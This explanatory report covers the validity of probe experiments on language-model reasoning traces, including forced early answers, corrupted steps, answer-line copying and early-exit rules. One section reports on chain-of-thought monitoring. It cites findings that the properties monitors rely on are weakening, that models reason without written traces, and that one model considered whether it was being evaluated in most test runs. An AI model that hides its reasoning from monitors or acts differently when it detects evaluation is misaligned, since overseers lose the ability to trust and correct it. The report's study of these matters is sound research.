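# Validity of Probe Experiments on Model Reasoning Traces and of Evaluation Prompts

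## What is a probe experiment on a reasoning trace, and what would make it valid?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end well. The trace often runs to thousands of words, in which the model tries an approach, checks a sum and sometimes starts again. Experiments are needed to find out whether the trace records how the model reached its answer, as it appears to, because the model produces it the same way it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next.

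Researchers try to find out mainly through probe experiments. In a behavioural probe, the researcher adds or changes text in the prompt or the trace and observes how the answer changes. In an activation probe, a simple classifier predicts some property from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each piece of text. In both cases, the prompt that the researcher built can itself affect the results. Some effects that researchers first attributed to the model's reasoning turned out to come from how they had prompted it.

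### The text the model receives

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model gets one continuous string of tokens (words and pieces of words). The chat template is the code that produces this string. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the template takes a list of messages, each with a role, and joins them end to end, with special tokens to mark where each message starts and stops. The system message holds instructions from whoever runs the service, such as the date or a required style, and the user does not see it. User messages hold what the person typed, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. After the last user message, the template adds a marker that opens an assistant message and leaves the message empty. The model continues from that marker until it produces the token that closes the message.

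Reasoning models write a thinking section before the answer. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) prints examples of the exact text for two families of freely downloadable models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. In one Qwen3 example, the system message contains the instruction "Solve the following problem" and a request to reply with a single letter. The user's message contains the question "Among the following exoplanets, which one has the highest density?" and possible answers lettered A to D. The assistant's message contains the thinking section, a trace of 7,639 tokens that begins "Okay, let's try to figure out which exoplanet has the highest density", followed by the letter D. Markers open all three messages and close the first two, and tags open and close the thinking section.

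The researchers supplied everything up to the marker for the assistant's message, and the model wrote the rest. But a researcher can also write part of the reply, because the model has no separate channel that marks who wrote what. Text that a researcher puts at the start of the model's reply is called a prefill. To see how Qwen3 answers without reasoning, Ballon and colleagues prefilled an empty, closed thinking section, so the model had to go straight to the answer. To stop the model partway through a trace, they added a sentence in the model's voice saying that the user was short of time and the solution must come now, then closed the section. The model didn't write that sentence, but it appears where the model's own reasoning goes. A version that only closed the section gave comparable results, which suggests that this particular sentence had little effect. A forced answer is one that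 a researcher gets in this way, by writing the start of the reply and leaving no room for reasoning.

The scaffold is everything around the content under study: the instructions, the template, the reply openings and, for an agent that uses tools, the software that runs the tools and returns their results. It can greatly affect a model's score. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison on a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, one Claude Opus model scored 56% with its worst scaffold and 84% with its best on tasks of the same difficulty level.

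### Four families of experiment

The simplest probe experiment interrupts a trace to learn when the model settled on its answer. The researcher cuts the trace off after, say, a tenth of its length, forces or requests an answer, and compares it with the one the model gives after the full trace. If the two answers match, the model may have spent the rest of the trace checking its answer, or the rest may have served no purpose.

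Researchers can also edit a trace to test whether the answer depends on the content of its steps. They change a number, insert a mistake, or reword or delete a sentence, then check whether the answer changes.

Hint experiments put a clue in the prompt and leave the trace unedited. The model answers each question with and without the clue. If the clue changes the answer but the trace never mentions it, the trace has left out something that influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023, using worked examples that pushed the model towards a particular answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) summarise the result in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, writing that the model's answers followed the bias while its explanations gave other reasons.

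Unlike the other methods, reading activations need not change any text the model goes on to use. The researcher collects activations from two sets of prompts that differ in some property and looks for a pattern that separates them. In the simplest version, the researcher averages the activations in each set to get m₁ and m₂, then subtracts to get a direction, d = m₁ − m₂. The score of a new activation h is the product h · d, which is large when h lies far along that direction. Researchers usually do this to test whether the model already carries some information, such as its eventual answer, before the trace states it. A successful reading shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

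This affects how people supervise AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well an overseer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical for one AI model to monitor another by reviewing both its actions and its reasoning text. In OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning text did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with endorsers from several leading laboratories, recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that the opportunity may be fragile.

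Later evidence supports the warning. In December 2026 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is models' need to write out their reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, the report found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the best model tested earlier could manage only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

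A developer who relies on traces therefore needs to know what they leave out. A badly built probe can make an informative trace look uninformative, or make a trace look trustworthy when the experiment only detected the model copying.

### Where the behavioural tests came from

Many of the current tests go back to Lanham and colleagues, who nearly all worked at the AI company Anthropic. Their main model was an assistant with 175 billion parameters, and it reasoned because the prompt opened its reply with "Let's think step by step". Its traces averaged four sentences. The work is now dated, but researchers still use its design, and some of the design's difficulties remain.

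The team wanted to know whether traces are faithful, meaning that they accurately represent the process behind the model's answer. Since nobody could observe that process directly, they listed ways in which a trace might be unfaithful and built a test for each. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from grade-school science to algebra. The model wrote 100 traces for each question. The team then used a fixed message to ask for the single most likely answer, prefilled the reply up to an opening bracket, and recorded the probability of each answer letter as the next token.

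The team first cut each trace off after every sentence, from an empty trace to the full one, and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as with the full trace. If the answer had stopped changing by some point, the later sentences were post hoc, written after the conclusion was fixed. To get one number per task, the team plotted the share of matching answers against the fraction of the trace supplied and took the area above the curve. The area is zero if the answer never changes and grows as the model relies more on the trace. It was 0.44 on AQuA, the algebra set, and 0.02 on the easiest science set.

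In the mistake test, a second model without the assistant training rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the studied model continued from there. The areas were somewhat larger, from 0.07 to 0.52, and the order of the tasks was almost the same. The paraphrasing test checked whether the model encodes useful information in its choice of words. A model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the trace, the original model finished it, and accuracy hardly changed. The filler test replaced the whole trace with strings of dots to check whether the benefit came merely from the extra computation that more tokens allow. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on some, perhaps because such strings never appeared in the model's training.

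Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one, which they read as less faithful reasoning in the larger model. Faithfulness is hard to separate from ability here. On the easiest science set, the larger model scored 96% both with and without a trace, so a trace could change little, while on AQuA its accuracy rose from 28% to 43% with a trace. They suggested that a model may rely more on its trace when it cannot do the task without one. A low area may therefore mean that the model ignores its reasoning or that the questions were easy for it.

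### What a valid result requires

A probe experiment is internally valid if the effect it measures comes from the factor the researcher names. Suppose a model answers better when it is given half of its trace. The content of the reasoning could explain the improvement, but so could the longer prompt, the style of careful thought, or the presence of words related to the subject. Ballon and colleagues tested these alternatives by replacing the trace with text of exactly the same length: random tokens, part of a trace for another question, or the original tokens in shuffled order. Across five models and two multiple-choice benchmarks, a full trace raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points over no reasoning. Random tokens changed accuracy by −4 to +4 points, another question's trace by −18 to +3, and shuffled tokens by +0.3 to +11. Length and style therefore do not explain the benefit, though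 a modest part of it remains when only the vocabulary is kept. Without such comparisons, a researcher cannot tell which factor caused the effect. An artefact can even reverse a conclusion, as *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows for a claimed trend with model size.

A result that passes that test can still lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Faithfulness is hard to measure. Lanham and colleagues said they had no separate way to see the model's real reasoning, so they could not check their tests against it or know how much weight each one deserved. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured what models can solve without a trace and how far models can control what a trace contains. Both plausibly matter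 for monitoring, but the OpenAI team calls them "imperfect proxies for monitorability".

Formatting can also make a measure diverge from the property it is meant to capture. Ballon and colleagues scored each answer by comparing the probabilities of the bare letters at the next token. In about 27% of cases, one model, Qwen3-8B, used a typesetting command that draws a box around the answer. In those cases it showed a strong bias towards A, and on the larger benchmark its accuracy was 34%, against 72% in the rest. Presumably a model that is about to write a formatting command puts most of its probability on the start of the command, so the score compares the small probabilities left for the letters. Anyone who took the score at face value would have concluded that the last tenth of the trace made the model worse at the questions.

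External validity is whether the finding holds for the prompts that models receive in real use. Those prompts may come with long system messages, tools and earlier conversation, and they rarely end in a half-written reply with an open bracket. The scaffold comparison on GAIA illustrates the risk of generalising from one setup, since a score from a single scaffold reflects both the model and the scaffold. The model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test before release. This makes it harder to assume that the model behaved as it would in real use, though it doesn't show that its behaviour changed.

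### An invented example: one added line

The following example, including the model's replies, is invented. A researcher asks a model how many pens Mia has left if she buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 15 pens. In its reasoning trace, the model calculates 7 × 12 = 84 and then 84 − 15 = 69. To find out whether the model depends on the first step, the researcher changes 84 to 94 in that step, deletes the second step, and lets the model continue. She then considers adding a line after the altered step to make the replies easier to score.

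| Line after "7 × 12 = 94" | A possible reply | What the reply measures |
|---|---|---|
| None; the model goes on reasoning | It recalculates, finds 84 and answers 69 | Whether the model repairs a mistake when it has room to do so |
| "Final answer:" | 79 | What the model can produce at once from the text in front of it |
| "Final answer: 69", kept from the original trace | 69 | Possibly no more than whether the model copies a stated answer |

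The altered step is identical in every row, but the reason for the answer differs. With no added line, 69 means that the model noticed the error. With the bare "Final answer:", the same model answers 79 because the line leaves no room for the correction it would have written. This could be misread as evidence that the model follows its written steps without checking them. In the last row the answer is 69 again, but for a different reason than in the first, and it could be misread as evidence that the model ignores its own arithmetic.

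This would be an internal validity problem if the researcher compared a run that had the line with a run that did not, because the line would be a second difference between them. If she used the same line in every run, it would not confound the comparison, but she would have a construct validity problem because she would be measuring immediate answers, or copying, and calling it reliance on reasoning. And if the model's users always let it finish reasoning, even a sound measurement of immediate answers would tell her little about what those users get.

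This kind of copying does happen. Lanham and colleagues had already noticed that traces almost always end by stating the answer. They therefore did not paraphrase whole traces, because the model would trivially have given the same answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines the same problem in experiments that corrupt individual steps. When a trace ends in an explicit answer line, these experiments detect where the answer text appears, though researchers had taken them as evidence of where the model does its computation. The result covers open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

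## If a model is stopped mid-reasoning and asked for its answer, does the reply show what it had concluded?

In the example of Mia's pens, the model answered 79 when prompted with the bare line "Final answer:", though it would have corrected itself with more room. The same thing can happen with an unaltered trace, because a model that has to answer at once will give some answer whether or not its reasoning has reached one. The best current evidence, mostly from competition mathematics, suggests that many answers taken early in a trace are guesses prompted by the request, while answers taken near the end are much more dependable.

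Researchers have used early answers to argue that much written reasoning is explanation after the fact. Developers also use early answers to decide when to cut a trace short, since long traces use a lot of compute.

### From a full trace to a curve

The researcher cuts copies of a finished trace at fixed points, puts each one back into the model's thinking section, closes the section, and forces or requests an answer. Plotting the replies against the fraction of the trace supplied gives an early-answering curve. The replies given with none of the trace also serve as a baseline for measuring how much reasoning helps.

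Ballon and colleagues cut each trace into tenths by token count and took the most probable answer letter at each point as the model's answer. They also recorded how much probability went to tokens other than answer letters, and how often the most probable letter changed from one tenth to the next.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% without reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, depending on the model. Accuracy rose most steeply over the last 40% of the trace. For gpt-oss-120b, the largest of the five models, the leading answer letter still changed between the 90% point and the full trace on 30% of the questions.

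Qwen3-8B's curve fell over the last tenth because of its boxed answers and the accompanying bias towards A. On GPQA Diamond, option A ranked first in 82% of the cases with a box and in 17% of those without. The fault was visible in the probability on tokens other than letters, which with the full trace was about 25% for Qwen3-8B and at most about 5% for the other models.

Closing a model's thinking section does not reliably stop its reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the closing marker partway through the traces of four open-weight models and let the models write their answers freely. In some replies, the models kept reasoning, often with second thoughts beginning "Wait", and then closed the thinking section again. Averaged over five benchmarks, this happened in 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the model and the rule used to choose the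 stopping point.

They looked more closely at R1-Distill-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on traces from its larger R1, using MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model never wrote a second closing marker when it had closed the reasoning section itself, but it did so in about 40% of cases when the cut removed more than 90% of the trace. A requested answer can therefore contain hundreds of tokens of the reasoning that the researcher meant to remove. A forced answer largely avoids this, but only because it leaves the model no room to continue reasoning.

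### The claim that models decide early

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. At each cut, they closed the thinking section and wrote the opening of the answer in the form the task required, such as the start of a box for a number or the start of a tool call. This gives a sequence A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning and Aₙ is the answer after the last sentence. They located the decision at the last change in the answer, the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁, and counted the tokens after it as no longer affecting the answer.

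In the raw sequences from Qwen3-4B's traces for mathematics questions, the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences about three times per trace. Datta and colleagues treated these episodes as noise and removed them by accepting a new answer only once it had held for several sentences in a row.

For Qwen3-4B, averaged over four kinds of task, the answer changed in 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Using a classifier on the model's activations to stop the trace once the answer seemed final saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by about 2%.

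The average combines tasks that behave very differently, and "decide early" describes tool selection well but mathematics poorly. Before smoothing, the model's answer never changed in 98% of queries that asked it to choose a tool from a list, 59% of those that asked it to choose among four options, and 19% of mathematics questions with short numeric answers.

Results on harder benchmarks also varied. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, 16% of the tokens came after the last change. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which accuracy was only 5%, the share was 50%. Smoothing raised these figures to 33% and 67%.

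The smoothing therefore affects the results considerably. It assumes that the model has already decided and that brief changes are noise, caused by the request occasionally disturbing it. If the model instead has no answer yet and guesses at each request, the brief changes are evidence of that, and smoothing hides them. A steady sequence of answers is also ambiguous, because a model can repeat the same guess. On a question with four options, a random guess matches the eventual answer a quarter of the time.

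### Two requests on the same partial trace

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, found a way to separate these possibilities. They generated one trace per problem and froze it. Every 64 tokens, they appended a short request for a boxed answer and let the model write up to 32 tokens. Each request went on a separate copy of the trace, so it couldn't affect later reasoning. Their main data covered 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed, using Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as R1-Distill-14B, three seeds, and three benchmarks: MATH-500 and two smaller sets of competition problems, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

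At each of these points, the researchers also tried a second wording of the request, taken from an existing early-stopping system called CertaIndex, while keeping the question and partial trace the same. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the traces and 16% of the time in the final third. A model that had settled on an answer, even a wrong one, should have given the same answer to both. So in more than half of the earliest cases, the wording of the request influenced at least one of the two answers.

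Over all 46,360 pairs, the two wordings were correct almost equally often, with a gap of 0.9 percentage points, so neither was simply worse. This similar accuracy may also explain why Ballon and colleagues found that two ways of stopping Qwen3 gave similar curves. A curve averages over many questions, and two requests can have the same average accuracy while producing different answers to the same question. Similar curves are therefore weak evidence that any individual early answer is stable.

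### A wrong answer that lasted for ten requests

On one MATH-500 problem, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the same wrong answer, 37, to ten requests in a row. The requests were 64 tokens apart, so the answer stayed the same for almost 600 tokens of reasoning before the model eventually reached the correct answer, 46. A rule that stops after three matching answers would have stopped at token 256 and submitted 37. Those three answers alone would not have shown whether the reasoning was complete.

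In another trace, the problem asked for the cosine of an angle, which is −24/25. The model answered 0 to the first 27 requests, which covered nearly half of the 3,683-token trace. It then answered B several times, although the question had no lettered options, before it reached the right answer. On "What fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches?", the model answered D to every request over more than two thirds of the trace. Presumably it was completing the request in a familiar format before its reasoning had produced anything to report.

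Two annotators labelled 134 stops in which matching answers had led to a wrong result. In 56.7% of them, the reasoning had not converged on an answer, and in another 18.7%, the reply was a formatting artefact such as the letter D. In the remaining 24.6%, the model had settled on a wrong value. These shares may differ in other settings because the cases came from one model on one benchmark, and the stopping rule required only a few matching answers, which made stops during unfinished reasoning more likely.

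### Persistence and completion

Mo and colleagues make the general point that a repeated answer shows that the answer has persisted, not that the reasoning is complete. Ten answers requested from one trace all depend on the same reasoning, so they share its mistakes and are not independent votes. If a model instead solves the problem ten separate times and reaches the same result, errors in single attempts tend to cancel out.

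Accepting an early answer because the model repeats it can greatly reduce accuracy. In 1,477 of 1,500 traces on MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answer three times in a row without hedging words such as "wait". The first such answer was correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the finished traces.

Requiring more matching answers before stopping reduces how often the submitted answer is one the model later abandons, but it also saves fewer tokens. When a single answer was enough to stop, this happened in 60% of stops. Requiring twelve matching answers lowered the share to 10.6% and saved 32% of the tokens. The share was 7% at 24 matching answers and no lower at 30, where only 8% of the tokens were saved.

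The twelve-answer rule made 216 of these premature stops. In 155 of them, the answer at the stop was wrong and the finished trace's answer was right. In 16 the reverse was true, and in the other 45 both answers were wrong but different. Some imbalance is unavoidable because most traces end correctly, but the rule would still have discarded 155 real corrections.

Better tuning did not avoid the problem when Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 stopping rules. They varied the number of answers compared, the share that had to match, the spacing of the requests, the minimum length of the trace and the filters for malformed replies. No rule passed any of the three acceptance gates they had fixed in advance. The strictest gate allowed a loss of 1 percentage point of accuracy and required a 10% saving in tokens, while the loosest allowed 3.5 points and required 30%. Each gate also required savings in most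 of the 18 combinations. The 40 rules that lost no more than 1 point of accuracy saved at most 0.2% of the tokens. The released CertaIndex rule for single traces saved 77–90% of the tokens but lost 56 to 70 points of accuracy.

The sweep doesn't prove that every such rule fails everywhere, partly because the gates applied to a development set in which each AIME combination had only six problems and all 18 combinations counted equally. One extra wrong answer in an AIME combination moves the average by about 0.9 points, nearly all the loss that the strictest gate allows. When Mo and colleagues weighted all problems equally, still no rule passed, but the best rule within the 1-point limit saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%. On the separate training problems, 478 rules passed the strictest gate, and 364 of those also passed on the test problems. The sweep does show that a developer who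 followed the protocol would have found no rule to adopt, and that a study reporting on one set of problems could easily have announced a success.

### Confidence at a pause

A different method passed all three gates. Dynamic early exit in reasoning, or DEER, comes from Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. The software waits until the model writes a word such as "Wait", which tends to mark the move from one line of thought to another. It replaces the word with the opening of a final answer, and the model writes a trial answer of n tokens. The software then takes the probability of the most likely token at each position and averages these values:

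C = (1/n) · Σₜ maxᵥ p(aₜ = v)

Here aₜ is the token at position t of the trial answer, and v ranges over all the tokens the model could have written there. If C exceeds a chosen threshold, the software closes the thinking section and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise the software discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning from where it paused.

At the strictest gate, a version of DEER lost 0.33 points of accuracy and saved 28.2% of the tokens. It also passed the gates on the test problems and on two models that were not used in the selection. DEER differs from the agreement rules in what it reads and in where in the reasoning it asks for an answer, so Mo and colleagues varied the two separately.

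| What the rule reads | Where it asks | Largest saving for a loss of at most 1 point | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | On the original schedule | 0.2% | 0 of 3 |
| Agreement | At pauses | 3.9% | 0 of 3 |
| Confidence | On the original schedule | 13.9% | 0 of 3 |
| Confidence | At pauses | 28.3% | 3 of 3 |

Most of the improvement comes from measuring the model's confidence, and asking for its answer at pauses adds a further gain. It seems plausible that pauses help, because they usually follow a finished line of thought, whereas a cut at a fixed token count can land in the middle of a calculation.

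High confidence (C) is a useful sign that a trace can stop, but the threshold needs checking for each model. DEER passed the gates with thresholds between about 0.97 and 0.995, but lost more than 11 points at 0.90. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. For these models, DEER added a second condition, that the model itself close the thinking section after the trial answer. On MATH-500, using only this second condition was more accurate than using only confidence. Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose along the trace for wrong answers as well as right ones.

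In the experiment that motivated DEER, Yang and colleagues closed R1-Distill-14B's thinking section after 20% of the reasoning, and the model still correctly answered 60.8% of the MATH-500 problems it had originally solved. They took this as a sign that much of the remaining reasoning was unnecessary. But they added only the closing marker and let the model write its conclusion freely. Koh and colleagues saw the same model continue reasoning after an early cut on the same benchmark, so some of those correct answers may depend on reasoning done after the cut. DEER's practical value doesn't depend on this point. Yang's 2026 version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* reports traces 19% to 80% shorter on average across 11 models and 10 benchmarks, with accuracy 0.3 to 5 points higher.

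### Requiring agreement across wordings

The two-wording result suggests another repair, accepting an early answer only if differently worded requests all produce it. Mo and colleagues propose this but did not test it. Jiang, Dong and colleagues had already built a version in *FoE* (2026). At regular intervals, their software puts four different requests to the same partial trace and samples twelve answers to each. It stops the reasoning only if the same answer makes up at least 60% of the samples for every request. It also restricts the replies to valid answer tokens, which should remove artefacts like the stray letter D.

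With this rule, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 70.0% to 75.6% while its traces became 53% shorter. The full method also steers the model away from likely errors in its first solution, so the improvement can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone. Agreement across wordings only rules out answers that depend on the wording. All four requests could still produce the same wrong answer, which further reasoning would have corrected.

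Jiang and colleagues also argue that a model's first solution is usually its best, which seems to conflict with Mo's results. They compared the first complete solution in a trace with the alternatives that followed. Excluding cases where both were right, the later solutions turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 13–21% of cases and corrected a wrong one in only 1–7%. Mo and colleagues found that wrong answers were corrected far more often than correct ones were lost. Both findings can be true because many of the stops that Mo and colleagues studied came before the model had completed any solution. Stopping a model after it finishes a solution may reduce accuracy only slightly, but stopping it because a provisional answer has repeated can reduce accuracy a lot.

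### How much an early answer can support

A forced answer shows what the model produces from a particular question, partial trace and request, which may not be a conclusion it had already reached. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) points out that a model writing a forced answer can combine information from its activations for all of the preceding text, so the answer may form only then. The model also has no way to decline, whereas a separate monitoring model that read the partial traces in the same work could reply "N/A" when the text did not yet settle the answer. Researchers can instead try to read the answer from activations without asking for it, though this has its own problems.

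Early answers still carry information about the reasoning so far. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports an experiment that deleted every sentence declaring an answer before the model saw the reasoning. This did not eliminate the gain in accuracy as the reasoning proceeded. When the researchers swapped in cues for a wrong answer, the model followed them only about 6–8% of the time. Copying a stated answer therefore can't be the main reason early answers improve.

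The answer a model gives when stopped may still be very different from the one it would reach with more reasoning. Ballon and colleagues gave other, mostly stronger models partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer. With the first 20% of a trace on GPQA Diamond, these models answered correctly 21–34% of the time when they had to answer at once, and 43–68% when they could continue reasoning. The traces came from a different model, so the gap may not be the same size when a model continues its own reasoning.

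The claim that models decide early therefore holds only in a narrower form. On tasks such as tool selection, the answer a model gives without reasoning is nearly always the same as its answer after reasoning. On mathematics, a forced answer that has stopped changing is poor evidence that the model has decided, and even weaker evidence that the rest of the trace is only explanation. The model may be checking its work in the later text, and the answer would stay the same if it found no errors.

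Early answers are safer to use for comparing matched prompts, because the request for an answer is then the same for both. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model 50 grade-school mathematics problems, each with and without a hint that stated the answer. Every 30 tokens, they sampled five forced answers and noted when at least four matched the model's own final answer. This happened at a median of 73% of the way through the trace without the hint and 3% with it. In 43 of the 50 pairs, it happened later without the hint.

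The hint stayed in the prompt throughout, so the early matches may be copies of it. Copying is not a problem if the aim is to detect that a shortcut was available, and Shen and colleagues do not claim that the method recovers the model's internal computation. A similar comparison between two models or two kinds of task would be harder to interpret, because asking for an early answer may lead to more guessing in one than in the other.

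## If a step in the reasoning is changed, does the effect show whether the model used that step?

Interrupting a trace shows how the answer develops, but not which earlier steps mattered. Researchers try to find that out with corruption studies, in which they damage some of the steps in a trace.

The results can mislead whether or not the answer changes. In small models, a large effect often shows only that the damaged part stated the answer. An unchanged answer may mean that the model didn't need the trace, that it repaired the damage, or that another step held the same information.

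### The inference behind a corruption study

Suppose a model receives a question and a trace c, and a researcher puts errors into the steps at position P to make a damaged trace c^P. The effect of the damage is the change in accuracy over many questions:

Δ_P = accuracy with c^P − accuracy with c

If Δ_P is clearly negative, researchers usually conclude that the model relied on the steps at P. The corruption has to be subtle, because garbled text could disrupt a model for other reasons. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses corruptions that break the causal chain but keep the language coherent.

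Garcia examined this inference in *The Last Word Often Wins*. The basic protocol has five conditions: the intact trace, errors in the first third, errors in the middle third, errors in the last third, and the question with no trace. Garcia then added versions in which the final answer line was missing or contradicted the steps before it.

An invented problem shows how these versions differ. A baker makes 5 trays of 12 rolls, sells 24 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does she fill? The correct answer is 9.

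| Condition | Text the model receives after the question | What the reply could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Intact trace | 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 24 = 36. 36 ÷ 4 = 9. The answer is 9. | 9 is the baseline result |
| Errors in the first third | 5 × 12 = **61**. 60 − 24 = 36. 36 ÷ 4 = 9. The answer is 9. | 9 may come from the later steps or from the answer line |
| Errors in the middle third | 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 24 = **37**. 36 ÷ 4 = 9. The answer is 9. | 9 may again come from the answer line |
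| Errors in the last third | 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 24 = 36. 36 ÷ 4 = **10**. The answer is **10**. | 10 may come from the last calculation or from the answer line |
| Errors in the last third, no answer line | 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 24 = 36. 36 ÷ 4 = **10**. | 10 now points to the last calculation |
| Contradictory answer line | 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 24 = 36. 36 ÷ 4 = 9. The answer is **10**. | 10 means the model put the answer line above correct working |
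| Question alone | None | 9 means the model didn't need the trace |

In the fourth row, the researcher has damaged both a calculation and a statement of the answer. An ordinary corruption study cannot show which one caused the effect.

### What happens without the answer line

Garcia's main test used Qwen 2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The traces were the benchmark's own worked solutions, which typically end in a line such as "The answer is 24".

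The model answered 97% of the problems correctly with the intact solution. Accuracy was 98% with errors in the first third of the solution and 97% with errors in the middle third, but it fell to 21% with errors in the last third. A researcher who saw only these figures would conclude that the last steps mattered most.

Garcia then removed the answer line and kept the reasoning. Errors in the last third now lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, from 96% to 92%, compared with 76 points before the removal. That is about a nineteenfold reduction, but the ratio is approximate because Garcia's detailed tables give the 76-point figure for 100 problems and the 4-point figure for 300. The largest remaining drop, 6 points, came from errors in the middle third.

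A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces showed a similar change on competition mathematics. Errors in the last third cut accuracy from 69% to 6% when the solutions ended in a boxed answer, but only from 54% to 51% when they did not.

Removing the answer line can create its own artefact. In some versions, Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, and Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence mostly fixed this, but the model's accuracy on undamaged traces was still only 27%, compared with 61% with the answer line. Garcia therefore also examined the 76 problems that this model solved in both formats. On these, errors in the last third of the trace lowered accuracy by 97 points with the line and by 11 points without it. This comparison is cleaner but covers only a quarter of the problems.

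### Does the model ignore the steps?

A further experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each combination. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the correct answer at these rates:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

The model did use the steps, since correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points when the answer line is wrong. Garcia emphasises that the steps make a difference of only 5 points when the line is correct, but a correct answer line nearly hides their effect. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, showed the same pattern, with 35% against 5% in the right-hand column.

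The wrong answer has to come late in the text to have much effect. When Garcia put it in a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B repeated it in 2% of cases, compared with 59% when it was the last step. Being last was not enough by itself, since in a separate test a closing sentence that contained no answer never led the model to the wrong value in 100 attempts.

One possible explanation is that models treat benchmark solutions differently from their own reasoning. To check this, Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B solve 300 problems, kept the 147 traces that reached the right answer, and attached a line stating a wrong answer to each. The model followed that line 69% of the time, close to the 63% for benchmark solutions.

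Yet the model seems to need the steps while it is writing them. When Garcia stopped it after the first step, it gave the right answer on fewer than 4% of the problems it would eventually solve. Corrupting a finished trace tests a different situation, because the trace already contains the result of the reasoning.

### Traces in which the first steps matter

Garcia also built 60 synthetic problems with traces that never restate the answer. The early steps name quantities from the question, and the later steps use those names in calculations. On these problems, Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored 80% with the intact trace and 3% with errors in the first third of the trace. It scored 72% with errors in the middle third and 70% with errors in the last third.

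The important position had moved from the end of the trace to the beginning. Garcia takes this as further evidence that corruption studies locate the answer text. That is hard to accept for these traces, because their first third contains the quantities the model has to derive the answer from, not the answer itself. A simpler interpretation is that a corruption study can detect real dependence on the working once there is no answer line to copy.

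Adding a correct answer line to the same traces raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 17% to 57%. When the added line was wrong, the model followed the wrong value 62% of the time.

### How the effect changes with model size

Larger models are less likely to follow a wrong answer line. On the same 100 problems, Qwen 2.5 followed it 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The largest model could answer 30% of the problems without any trace, but that doesn't explain its low rate, because it followed the wrong line only once on the other 70.

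Other 14-billion-parameter models were much less resistant, so size is not the only factor. Phi-4 followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and Qwen3-14B 48% of the time in a somewhat different version of the test. Garcia also reports rates of 98–100% for some 7-billion-parameter models. Most of these rates come from a version with a stronger closing statement, and the 100% for the Qwen model of this size counts a reply of −260 as following a line that gives 260. Strict matching lowers that figure to 30%, though the model gave no correct answers by either count.

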